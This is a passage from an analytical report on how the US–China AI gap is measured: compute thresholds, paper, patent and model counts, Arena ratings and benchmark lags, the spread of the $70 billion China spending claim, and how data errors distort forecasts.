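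Better algorithms are one reason outsiders overestimate training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could use less than 2 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ a year earlier. A forecaster who assumes that a better model must have used more compute will then overestimate how much it used. Training compute is therefore a poor basis for comparing models released several years apart, though it is a fair one for models from the same year.

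Regulators face the same difficulty when they use a fixed compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for California's AI safety law. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now says this threshold alone could miss some capable models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June 2026 the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead.

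A country can also train a strong model with far less capacity than the leader has. Horinger's chips can do about 0.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. A Chinese developer would still need algorithms as efficient as Anthropic's and software that kept 100,000 chips working together. The 14-to-1 gap with Colossus 2 would not rule out a training run of that size, but it would limit how many such runs and experiments the developer could carry out and how many users it could serve.

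## Counting papers, patents and models, and testing the models

Papers, patents, released models and test scores are outputs of AI work, and each measures capability more directly than the one before. A paper may describe an idea that never works outside a laboratory, while a test score shows how a finished model performed on particular tasks.

### Papers

The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) credits China with 23.2 per cent of the world's AI publications and 69.7 per cent of AI patents. Both figures are for 2023 and come from the previous edition of the index, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI puts China's shares for 2024 at 17.8 per cent of papers and 74.2 per cent of patents.

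The two editions show China's share of papers falling by nearly a quarter in a year because more of the 2024 papers have no recorded country. OpenAlex, the open database that Stanford HAI uses, had no country for 20.7 per cent of the papers in 2023 and 39.3 per cent in 2024. Among papers with a known country, China's share was 29.2 per cent in both years. The American share rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.0 per cent, although the published figures show a drop from 9.2 to 7.3 per cent. This correction assumes that the papers without a country come from the same mix of countries as the rest, which may not be true.

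Stanford HAI identifies AI papers by running the titles and abstracts of English-language computer science papers through a classifier that sorts them into 15,000 topics. This excludes papers written in Chinese and most AI work in other fields. The definition is broad within computer science, where it covers 41 per cent of papers, including work on older techniques such as evolutionary computation.

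Percentages can also change meaning between editions. Machine learning's share of AI papers is 75.7 per cent in the 2025 edition and 37 per cent in the 2026 edition, yet the number of machine learning papers rose from about 184,000 to 196,000. A paper can have several topic labels. The older figure is a share of papers, and the newer one seems to be a share of labels, since 196,000 is 37 per cent of the 529,000 labels in the chart.

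China's lead shrinks or disappears when only highly cited papers are counted. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 had an American author and 41 had a Chinese one, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers. If at least six of those had no author in mainland China, counting Hong Kong as part of China would put China first. MUFG, which republishes the ranking, includes Hong Kong in China, so two charts based on the same data can have different leaders.

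Paper counts also miss a growing part of American research, because company laboratories are publishing less of their work. Companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022 and six of those of 2024, but they produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025.

### Patents

China's lead in patents is much larger, with about 98,000 AI patents granted in 2024 and about 15,900 for the United States. (Stanford HAI's text gives the American number as 15,290, but its chart gives 15,920, which fits the stated share of 12.1 per cent.)

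Each country sets its own standard for granting patents. American courts reject patents on abstract ideas, which rules out many claims to algorithms. Local governments in China subsidised people who obtained patents for years, which encouraged applications for minor inventions. A count of granted patents therefore combines patents of quite different value. The label "AI patent" is also loose, and Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in wind power and other energy technology.

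Analysts often allow for a patent's quality by counting the later patents that cite it. American inventions received 51.9 per cent of the citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese inventions 29.8 per cent. Ten years after publication, 19 per cent of American AI patents have no citations, compared with 44 per cent of Chinese ones.

Patent citation counts probably overstate the United States' strength. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and American applicants have a legal duty to disclose relevant earlier inventions they know about, so they cite a lot. Stanford HAI contrasts America's 51.9 per cent of citations with its 12.1 per cent of grants, but the first figure covers 15 years and the second only 2024. In 2015 America's share of grants was 42.8 per cent, and those older patents have had longer to collect citations.

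| Measure | United States | China | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | China, 2.4 to 1 |
| Citations to AI papers, 2024 | 12.6% | 20.6% | China, 1.6 to 1 |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 | United States, 1.1 to 1 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | China, 6.2 to 1 |
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.7 | 7.0 | China, 1.5 to 1 |
| Citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 51.9% | 29.8% | United States, 1.7 to 1 |

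Luxembourg ranks second in the world in patents per head, behind South Korea, with 12.3 per 100,000 people, but that is only about 80 patents. Multinational companies often hold patents through subsidiaries there for tax reasons, so its rank may have little to do with research.

### Model counts

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index uses Epoch AI's database of AI models for two different counts. The research chapter counts "notable" models released in 2025, with 50 from American organisations and 30 from Chinese ones. The policy chapter counts every model in the database, with 1,618 for the United States and 849 for China. These larger figures are running totals up to 2025, but MUFG describes them as new releases in that year. The American total was 237 in 2018, so the United States has added about 200 models a year since then.

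According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it has more than 5,000 citations
- it cost more than $1 million to train, or 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- it has more than a million monthly users
- it was the best model at some task of real interest, usually shown by a recognised benchmark (a standard test)
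- it has equivalent historical importance
- Epoch AI's staff judge it to be equally notable

Several of these conditions probably favour American models. A Chinese model that matches a rival's results on a small budget can't qualify on cost, and the cost threshold rises whenever someone trains a more expensive model. Few models can collect 5,000 citations in their first year, so most recent models have to qualify in other ways, including by staff judgement. Epoch AI's staff find models by following news coverage and the main laboratories, and may take months to add less prominent ones. Models from smaller Chinese developers are more likely to be among these.

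The citation threshold has also changed. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* set it at 1,000 citations. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists three updates between June 2024 and July 2025, and none mentions the threshold.

Models added late to the counts cause a bigger problem. The 2025 AI Index counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024. The 2026 edition counted 50 and 30 for 2025, and The Next Web compared the two editions and reported that China's count had doubled. But the 2026 edition also reports that every major region released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, so China's count for 2024 must have risen from 15 to more than 30 as Epoch AI added models it had missed. The 2025 figures will probably rise too.

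Each model counts as one, regardless of its importance. OpenAI has 19 notable models for 2025 and Anthropic has seven, although an Anthropic model led the best-known public ranking in March 2026. Stanford HAI credits a joint model to every country where one of its authors works, as it does with papers.

The broad count doesn't depend on judging which models are notable, but its coverage is weak. It includes no models from sub-Saharan Africa, although researchers there have built several for African languages. It also includes only a small share of all released models. Developers uploaded about 1.2 million to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in 2025 alone.

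### The "2.7 per cent" gap

Stanford HAI reported in its news summary of the 2026 AI Index, under the heading "The Lead Evaporates", that the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. The figure is from Arena, a public website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the chess scale, the predicted chance that users prefer model A to model B is

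1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

where A and B are the two ratings. According to Stanford HAI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, the top Chinese model, had 1,464. The formula turns the 39-point difference into a 56 per cent chance, so users would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

Stanford HAI got 2.7 per cent by dividing the 39-point gap by a rating of 1,464. This percentage is meaningless because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any predictions, but would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 per cent. Quartz reported the gap as 2.7 percentage points, as if it were a difference between two percentage scores. The Next Web compared it with 2023 benchmark gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, which are in a different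 unit, and contrasted it with America's 23-to-1 lead in private investment.

The 39-point difference is meaningful, but it measures which answers users prefer. If both models answer an easy question well, the vote depends on tone and taste, so ratings can be close even when one model is much better at hard tasks. Companies can also influence their scores. Stanford HAI cites research showing that some could test several versions of a model on Arena before publishing one. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a typical random error of 10 points in its rating, and publishes the highest-rated version, its score will be about 15 points too high on average, more than a third of the gap between the two countries.

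In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). Axios reported the result in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a very different picture of the model.

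UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested only Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required exploiting browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. The evaluators called their results preliminary. These results and the Arena win can both be correct, because writing a web page that users like and breaking into a network are different skills. But one win on Arena was far too little evidence that America had lost its lead.

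### Scores from many benchmarks

Epoch AI and CAISI use methods that rely less on personal judgment. Each combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, then compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explains the calculation. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

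chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Software estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. Doing well on a test full of hard tasks raises a model's estimated ability more than doing well on one that every model passes. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and converts the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

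On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 has about a 76 per cent chance and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

The choice of tests matters more here than random error. On the three mathematics tests, DeepSeek's model scored 96 or 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100, so there would seem to be hardly any gap if only mathematics were tested. On a private software test that CAISI built, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek's published results put its model level with American ones released only two months earlier. DeepSeek chose those tests, and most were public, so some of the answers may have been in the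 training data of any of the models.

CAISI also has an interest in the result. NIST, the agency that houses it, says the White House has told CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and assess "adversary AI systems". But CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on one science test. These are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure more than DeepSeek's.

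Faulty test questions also affect comparisons. Stanford HAI reports that up to 42 per cent of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, with the highest rate on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally refers to the 50 questions that software ranked as most likely to be faulty. If it does here, 21 of those 50 were faulty, a much smaller problem than 42 per cent of the whole test.

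### How many months behind

Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, every top-ranked model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

Other estimates cover narrower groups of models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's own figure from a technical paper. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports AISI's estimate for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports another by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The newest figure, from late November 2026, is in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

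| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its own V4 model and the leading models | 3–6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models and leading American ones | 4 months |
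| Ahmed, November 2026 | Chinese models and their competitors | "Up to nine months" |

Ahmed's figure is a warning about what may happen, so it doesn't show that the lag has reached nine months. Seven or eight months is the best single estimate of the lag in the general ability of released models, because it comes from the two sources that cover the most skills.

The lag between two groups of models, measured in months, can change while the gap between their scores stays the same. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and that open-weight models have been 8 points behind closed ones in 2026. At that pace, 8 points would be about seven months, but Epoch AI gives the lag as four months. Scores rise in jumps, so a leading model can first pass a given level well before or after the date on a smooth trend line.

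Published percentages for the AI gap between the US and China can't all be on the same scale. Stanford HAI gave 0.4 per cent for February 2025 and 2.7 per cent for March 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9 per cent in May 2026 and 6 per cent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", although both Stanford figures are lower. Combined into one series, these figures would show the gap tripling between March and May 2026, then shrinking by two thirds by October.

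All of these comparisons leave out the stronger models that companies use internally before release. Suppose an American company uses its best model for five months before releasing it, and a Chinese company waits one month. A measured lag of eight months between their releases would then mean a lag of 12 months between the models they have internally. Forecasts of military power or the speed of AI research depend on the internal lag.

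### Ceilings and floors

Most benchmarks give a model's average score, or test whether it can solve a problem at all. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that this measures what a model can do at its best and hides how reliably it gets simple things right. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four close variants.

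Each model answered each question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in all. One mistake can lower it a lot. If a model gets three variants right every time and the fourth right five times out of six, its ordinary accuracy for the group is 96 per cent. Its strict score is only 33 per cent, because that is the chance that four attempts chosen at random from the six at the fourth variant are all correct.

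The top five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try and averaged 85.8 per cent on the strict score, which counts a question only if all 16 tries are right. If mistakes were spread evenly, a model with 97 per cent accuracy would get all 16 right only about 61 per cent of the time, so the errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, 73 per cent of wrong answers involved visual tasks, such as counting objects or reading colours in a picture.

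The exam would not be a fair way to compare countries. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of seven models, all American, had failed. This would probably raise a Chinese model's rank, because the questions were selected for being hard for American models.

Reliability can still change how large the gap between countries looks. In the joint government test, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it in six and seven. An analyst who asked only whether each country had a model that could finish the attack would have found no difference between them.

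## How weak numbers spread through the press into policy

Policymakers seldom see the data behind an AI statistic. They usually read the figure in a briefing or news story, after several people have repeated it and someone has shortened the description of what it measures. One well-documented example is the claim that China would spend $70 billion on AI in 2020.

### The $70 billion claim

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, estimated at a breakfast event that total spending on "artificial intelligence systems in China" had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She published no method. Total spending normally includes what companies and consumers pay, so she was not describing a government budget, and she didn't mention research.

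The figure soon appeared beside American ones. *China Leaving US Behind on Artificial Intelligence* (Pawlyk, 2018) quoted Jamieson telling the audience to "go compare what we're spending to what China is spending". The story then cited an estimate by the research group Govini that the Pentagon had spent $7.4 billion on emerging technologies in fiscal 2017, about a third of it on AI. That is roughly $2.4 billion, although the same story puts the Pentagon's AI spending at "hundreds of millions". On the same day, The Next Web (2018) wrote that Jamieson herself had cited American spending of "a couple billion". Neither of the other accounts quotes her giving an American figure, so The Next Web may have attributed the figure in Pawlyk's story to her.

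A year later Dan Wood and Bradley Bowman used the claim in an opinion article for The Hill, a Washington newspaper. They contrasted the $70 billion with the Pentagon's reported plan to invest about $4 billion in AI research in fiscal 2020, a ratio of more than 17 to 1. But the $70 billion was a forecast of all AI spending in China, by anyone, while the $4 billion was one American department's research budget.

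Other writers went further, describing the spending in ways Jamieson had not. MIT Technology Review described the $70 billion as what the Chinese government would spend. The Next Web's *Why China's military AI budget is irrelevant* recalled a belief that China was spending tens of billions a year on military AI.

### Where the figures may have come from

Both of Jamieson's numbers match published forecasts for the whole world. In September 2017 the market research firm IDC (2017) forecast $12.0 billion in worldwide spending on AI systems that year. The trade publication CIO Dive had already reported a Bank of America forecast, based on IDC research, that the AI industry would grow to $70 billion by 2020. According to The Robot Report, that forecast was for the global market.

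Someone preparing the speech may have attributed two world totals to China. This is a guess, because round numbers can match by chance and Jamieson's sources are not public. If it is right, most of the $12 billion was American, since IDC put the United States at nearly 80 per cent of the world total. That leaves about $2.5 billion for every other country combined.

Whatever its origin, the forecast should have looked doubtful at the time. IDC expected the whole world to spend $57.6 billion on AI systems in 2021, less than Jamieson expected China alone to spend in 2020.

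Later figures for China were also much lower. Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) reports a forecast by the Internet Society of China. Ukrainian News' *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020* gives an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. CGTN's *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023) and IDC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Market Will Exceed US$26.7 Billion by 2026* (2022) give two forecasts by IDC.

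| Source | What it measures in China | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamieson | Spending on AI systems | 2020 | At least $70 billion |
| Internet Society of China | AI market | 2020 | $10.3 billion |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | AI industry | 2020 | $43.4 billion |
| IDC | AI spending | 2023 | $14.75 billion |
| IDC | AI investment | 2026 | $26.69 billion |

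The two Chinese figures for 2020 differ by a factor of four, probably because one organisation counted far more companies as part of the AI industry. Even the larger one is 38 per cent below Jamieson's minimum. A reader who misses the currency in the Xinhua headline could also easily mistake 71 billion yuan for $70 billion and think it confirms her figure.

### How far the correction reached

In December 2019 Acharya and Arnold published the CSET paper that put China's public spending on AI research in 2018 at a few billion dollars. They objected that commentators kept treating Jamieson's figure as public research money, but they did not offer a competing estimate of total spending.

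Several news outlets covered the paper. The South China Morning Post reported in *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* that the lower estimate, if accurate, would undercut key assumptions behind calls for more American investment. The Star (2019), a Malaysian newspaper, ran a story under the same headline. MIT Technology Review called the origin of the $70 billion "something of a mystery" in the same article that mislabelled the figure as government spending.

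The Next Web's writer accepted the correction, agreeing that China probably wasn't wildly outspending the United States on defence research, but still argued that readers should worry because all AI is military AI, a claim that doesn't depend on any spending figure.

CCAS's *China-AI*, a news item from an Indian research centre, misreports CSET's estimate of China's civilian AI spending as about $90 million to $2 billion. CSET's range for all civilian research was $1.7–5.7 billion. For basic research alone, its low estimate was $90 million and its high estimate was 2 billion yuan, or $290 million. The centre seems to have copied the low estimate in dollars and the high one in yuan, then labelled both as dollars.

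The looser claim of "tens of billions" also persisted. In February 2019 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the claim that Chinese national and local government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars" (CNAS, 2019). Gregory Allen used almost the same words in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a congressional commission in 2022 or later.

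Allen's sentence doesn't strictly contradict CSET, because he was describing the cost of carrying out China's 2017 AI plan and gave no time period. At CSET's high estimate of $8.4 billion a year, public research spending would pass $20 billion within three years. But many listeners would take "tens of billions" as an annual amount. His example was that at least two regional governments had each committed to investing 100 billion yuan, and such commitments are a poor guide to actual spending.

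More recent work is closer to CSET's view. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future judged that China's central government funding for AI was probably slightly below US federal investment.

### An industry target reported as a government bet

Jamieson had offered her estimate to put "into perspective" China's aim of having, by 2030, a domestic AI industry that she described as "boasting [$]150 billion in cash". The aim comes from the AI plan that China's State Council, its cabinet, published in July 2017.

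According to CNAS's *China's AI dreams*, the plan aimed for China's core AI industries to be worth more than 150 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan by 2030, with related industries worth ten times as much. At the same exchange rate, 1 trillion yuan is about $150 billion, so "150 billion" can refer to the 2020 target in yuan or the 2030 target in dollars.

Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Future of Humanity Institute) specifies that the 2020 target is for gross output, the total value of what the industry produces. A government that wants its carmakers to produce $100 billion of cars isn't promising to spend $100 billion, since customers pay for the cars. The AI target similarly includes sales to private buyers and doesn't show how much the state will contribute. Ding calculated that reaching the target would take a tenfold increase in three years, which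 implies that the core industry produced only about 15 billion yuan, or $2.3 billion, in 2017.

At least one news story presented the target as spending on the day it was announced. *China thinks it can build better AI than Google* (Pachal, 2017) had a headline ending "by spending tons of money" and opened by saying that China was "willing to bet $150 billion". The next paragraph correctly described a plan to create a $150 billion domestic industry by 2030, but anyone who read only the headline and first sentence would have wrongly thought the government had budgeted that amount.

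### A city fund against a federal budget

In 2018 the city of Tianjin announced a fund of about $15 billion for its AI industry. Savage and Scola (2019) compared it with past US federal spending on AI research, which looked small beside it. Colvin and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, used this as their example of a misleading comparison. The American figure was money the federal government had actually spent on research in one year, while the Tianjin figure did not appear to be annual, for research, from the central government or actually spent.

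Two of these differences can be roughly corrected. Under CSET's assumptions about guidance funds, Tianjin's fund would have invested at most about $1 billion a year, roughly equal to the US civilian budget request for AI research in fiscal 2020. This reduces the ratio from 15 to 1 in Tianjin's favour to about 1 to 1 at most. The fund's money would still include private capital and could pay for things other than research.

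Allen made a similar comparison in 2019 but took more care over time periods. He compared a $15 billion, ten-year Shanghai programme with $2 billion over five years from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He concluded that the federal government was at risk of "being outspent by a provincial government of China", according to a summary on CSET's website. On his figures, Shanghai would spend $1.5 billion a year and DARPA $0.4 billion. But DARPA is only one agency, and planned federal spending on AI research in fiscal 2020, including all of defence, was nearly $5 billion. That is more than three times Shanghai's annual amount, even if the city raised the full $15 billion.

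The same summary overstates what Colvin and colleagues found. Its author wrote that China and the United States report their data so differently that no comparisons are possible, but Colvin and colleagues had judged one of the four Chinese funding channels comparable with American spending and two partly comparable.

National funds attract similar headlines. Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* explains that China plans to raise $138 billion for a state venture fund over 20 years, partly from private firms. That averages $6.9 billion a year for several technologies, but the headline mentions only AI.

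### Many reports, one origin

In circular reporting, several sources seem to confirm a number but all draw on one origin. By the end of 2019, a researcher checking the $70 billion figure could have found it in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Military.com, The Next Web, The Hill, the South China Morning Post and MIT Technology Review. All six were repeating one speech and had measured nothing themselves, so another outlet repeating it would have added no evidence.

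In a 2009 BMJ article, the neurologist Steven Greenberg documented this process in science by mapping 242 papers on the belief that a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease damages muscle in people with a rare muscle disorder. Authors tended to cite papers that supported the belief and ignore those that weakened it. Many papers repeated the belief without adding data, which he called amplification. Some authors cited a hypothesis as if it were fact, which he called invention. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications that used the belief to justify funding.

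Amplification fits the $70 billion case well. It is less clear whether writers ignored contrary evidence, since several outlets reported CSET's correction. Journalists and officials also cite their sources less fully than scientists do, so it would be hard to draw a citation map as complete as Greenberg's.

A more recent number shows how hard it can be to notice that two news stories have the same origin. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that China was preparing a five-year plan to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres. Reuters' *China Prepares $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* repeated the story, credited Bloomberg, and noted that the Chinese organisations Reuters contacted had not immediately responded, so a reader who saw both headlines still had only Bloomberg's evidence.

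*China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026), by the Chinese policy research firm Trivium China, notes that officials had projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years when they launched data infrastructure guidelines in January 2025. If Bloomberg's plan is the same one, as Trivium argues, a forecaster who recorded a commitment in each year would count $295 billion twice. Reuters also mentioned that large American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026. That is about 2.4 times the five-year Chinese total, but the Chinese plan averages about $59 billion a year, so the ratio for a single year is nearly 12 to 1.

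### Caveats change too

A warning attached to a number can change just as the number does. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) finds that America's private AI investment was 23 times China's, but says that private figures "likely understate" China's total AI spending, citing the $184 billion from guidance funds.

Quartz reported that the figure "significantly understates" China's spending and credited that judgement to Stanford HAI, whose statement was about the probability of an understatement, not its size. Quartz may be right about the size, since adding guidance funds can cut the ratio to between 9 and 14. It also wrote that the funds had invested the $184 billion "since 2000", although the total only runs to 2023.

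CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* dropped the Index's "likely" and reported that the Index "is explicit that this comparison understates" China's spending. Its subheading, "The investment gap is large but understated", reversed the meaning, because if China spends more than the figures show, the gap is smaller than it looks.

The Next Web quoted the caveat accurately and explained it, but only in the middle of the article. The headline said that China was "spending 23 times less", without the word "private", and the conclusion described a spending gap of "23 to 1 and growing". Many readers see only the headline and conclusion.

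### Why people choose the number they quote

Speakers tend to quote figures that help their case. Jamieson was arguing that the Air Force needed to change how it gathers and analyses intelligence. According to MIT Technology Review, the Pentagon was using exaggerated talk of an AI race to recruit help from technology companies. Jensen Huang wanted to sell chips to China when he said that half of AI researchers were Chinese. The British department that cited £100 billion of investment was defending its own record.

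Chinese officials and media have reasons to publicize both high and low investment figures. A local government that announces a 100 billion yuan fund looks ambitious whether or not it raises the money. A low national figure, however, makes China's progress look more impressive. China Services Info's *Report affirms China's AI rise* opens by describing China as catching up "despite a 23-fold US investment advantage", which makes Chinese companies look very efficient.

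A speaker's stake in an argument does not prove a number wrong. Allen wanted the United States to take Chinese competition more seriously, and his figures for Shanghai and DARPA were accurate enough as a description of two announcements. But a speaker's stake is a good reason to look up the number they left out. Jamieson left out IDC's estimate that Americans accounted for most of the world's AI spending.

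### Whether the numbers changed decisions

A number influences a decision if a different number would have led to a different decision. For example, a legislature that set its AI budget at half of China's would be basing its decision on the figure for China's total. Officials who have already decided may cite a number only to support their choice. Both uses sound the same in a speech, so a researcher needs other evidence to tell them apart. This could be a memo from before the decision in which the amount requested depends on the figure, or a case where someone corrected the figure and officials had a chance to respond.

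Most of the evidence on the effect of the $70 billion figure is about policymakers' fears. MIT Technology Review wrote that the figure had "helped fan a deep-seated fear" among policymakers that the United States was losing. Colvin and colleagues, who were advising the US government, wrote that uneven comparisons had in some cases alarmed policymakers. Ding told Fortune (2019) that misinformation could push the United States into overreacting to China or adopting misguided policies. These are informed opinions, but none identifies a decision that better numbers would have changed.

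In February 2019, seven months after the speech, President Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to give AI priority in their research spending. The timing is consistent with the speech having influenced the order. However, the South China Morning Post connects the order to a memo from the defence secretary, James Mattis, who reportedly suggested a national strategy to keep pace with China. The newspaper's account of the memo mentions no spending figure, and China's 2017 plan was alarming enough to explain such a memo without Jamieson's estimate.

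In November 2019, just before CSET published its paper, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI policy, said that China was investing more in AI than the United States. CSET's correction allows a rough test of whether that belief was the commission's main reason for wanting more money. If it was, the commission should have become less insistent once CSET found otherwise. In March 2021 it asked for $40 billion of government spending as a "modest down payment", according to The Washington Times (2021). The newspaper reported a different concern, that only the largest companies and countries could afford to make breakthroughs.

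This suggests that by 2021 the commission's case did not depend on China outspending America. The evidence is weak, though, because the commissioners may have doubted CSET's estimate or relied on other comparisons. The commission's drafts and staff papers from 2019 and 2020 would be the best place to find out.

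## What bad data does to a forecast

When a forecaster projects a statistic into the future, an error in it can grow, shrink or stay the same size, depending on the kind of error and the forecaster's formula.

### How each fault affects a projection

Call the true value of a quantity in year t T(t) and the published value P(t). A multiplier s(t) links them:

P(t) = s(t) × T(t)

A source that misses a fifth of all deals has a multiplier of 0.8, and a total that counts some money twice has one above 1. Growth in the published figure is then

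P(t+1) ÷ P(t) = [s(t+1) ÷ s(t)] × [T(t+1) ÷ T(t)]

If the multiplier never changes, the first bracket equals 1 and the published growth rate is correct. Every level, including those in the forecast, is still wrong by the same factor, which also makes any dates that depend on the levels wrong. If the level is wrong by a factor b and the series grows by a factor g each year, the forecast date for reaching a threshold is wrong by ln b ÷ ln g years. If the published level is half the true one, the forecast date is one year late for a series that doubles annually and about 14 years late for a series that grows by 5 per cent a year.

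If the definition of AI spending widens over time, published spending grows faster than true spending. Suppose true spending grows by 20 per cent a year and the widening definition raises the published figure by a further 10 per cent each year. Published spending then grows by 32 per cent a year (1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32). After five years, it is about four times its starting level, while true spending is about 2.5 times its starting level.

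The multiplier can also fall. Stanford HAI's total for corporate investment was 2.5 times private investment in 2021 but only 1.7 times in 2025, so the total understated how fast private investment grew.

Many projections use just two figures, an early one and a late one. An error in the late figure then does damage twice, because it raises both the starting point and the growth rate. If that figure is too high by a factor e, the history covers n years and the forecast runs m years ahead, the forecast is too high by

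e^(1 + m/n)

A 20 per cent error in the data becomes a 63 per cent error in a five-year forecast based on three years of history, or 31 per cent if the forecast is based on ten.

Random errors matter most when an analyst compares many countries to estimate the effect of an input, such as how much capability rises with investment. They make the effect look weaker than it is:

estimated slope = true slope × var(x) ÷ (var(x) + var(error))

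Here var(x) is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true input across countries, and var(error) is the variance of the measurement errors. Suppose each doubling of investment truly adds 10 points to a country's score. If countries typically differ by two doublings (a variance of 4) and the errors are typically one doubling (a variance of 1), the analyst will estimate 8 points per doubling. Errors of that size are realistic, since the OECD's figure for British investment in 2025 is 2.3 times Quid's. Among similar countries that typically differ by only one doubling, the same errors reduce the estimate to 5 points.

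The formula assumes that the errors are unrelated to the true values. A forecaster can still use the weaker slope to predict scores from equally noisy data, because it already allows for the noise. But the slope would mislead a minister who wants to know what doubling investment would achieve.

### The $70 billion claim, extended to 2025

General Jamieson's figures for AI spending in China were $12 billion in 2017 and at least $70 billion in 2020, though both may actually have been forecasts for the whole world. They imply growth of 80 per cent a year, since (70 ÷ 12)^(1/3) = 1.80. Five more years at that rate would bring spending to about $1.3 trillion in 2025. Stanford HAI counted $581.69 billion of corporate AI investment worldwide that year, including acquisitions.

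The table repeats the calculation with the two Chinese estimates for 2020, keeping $12 billion as the starting point.

| Figure used for 2020 | Growth per year | Projection for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jamieson, $70 billion | 80% | $1.3 trillion |
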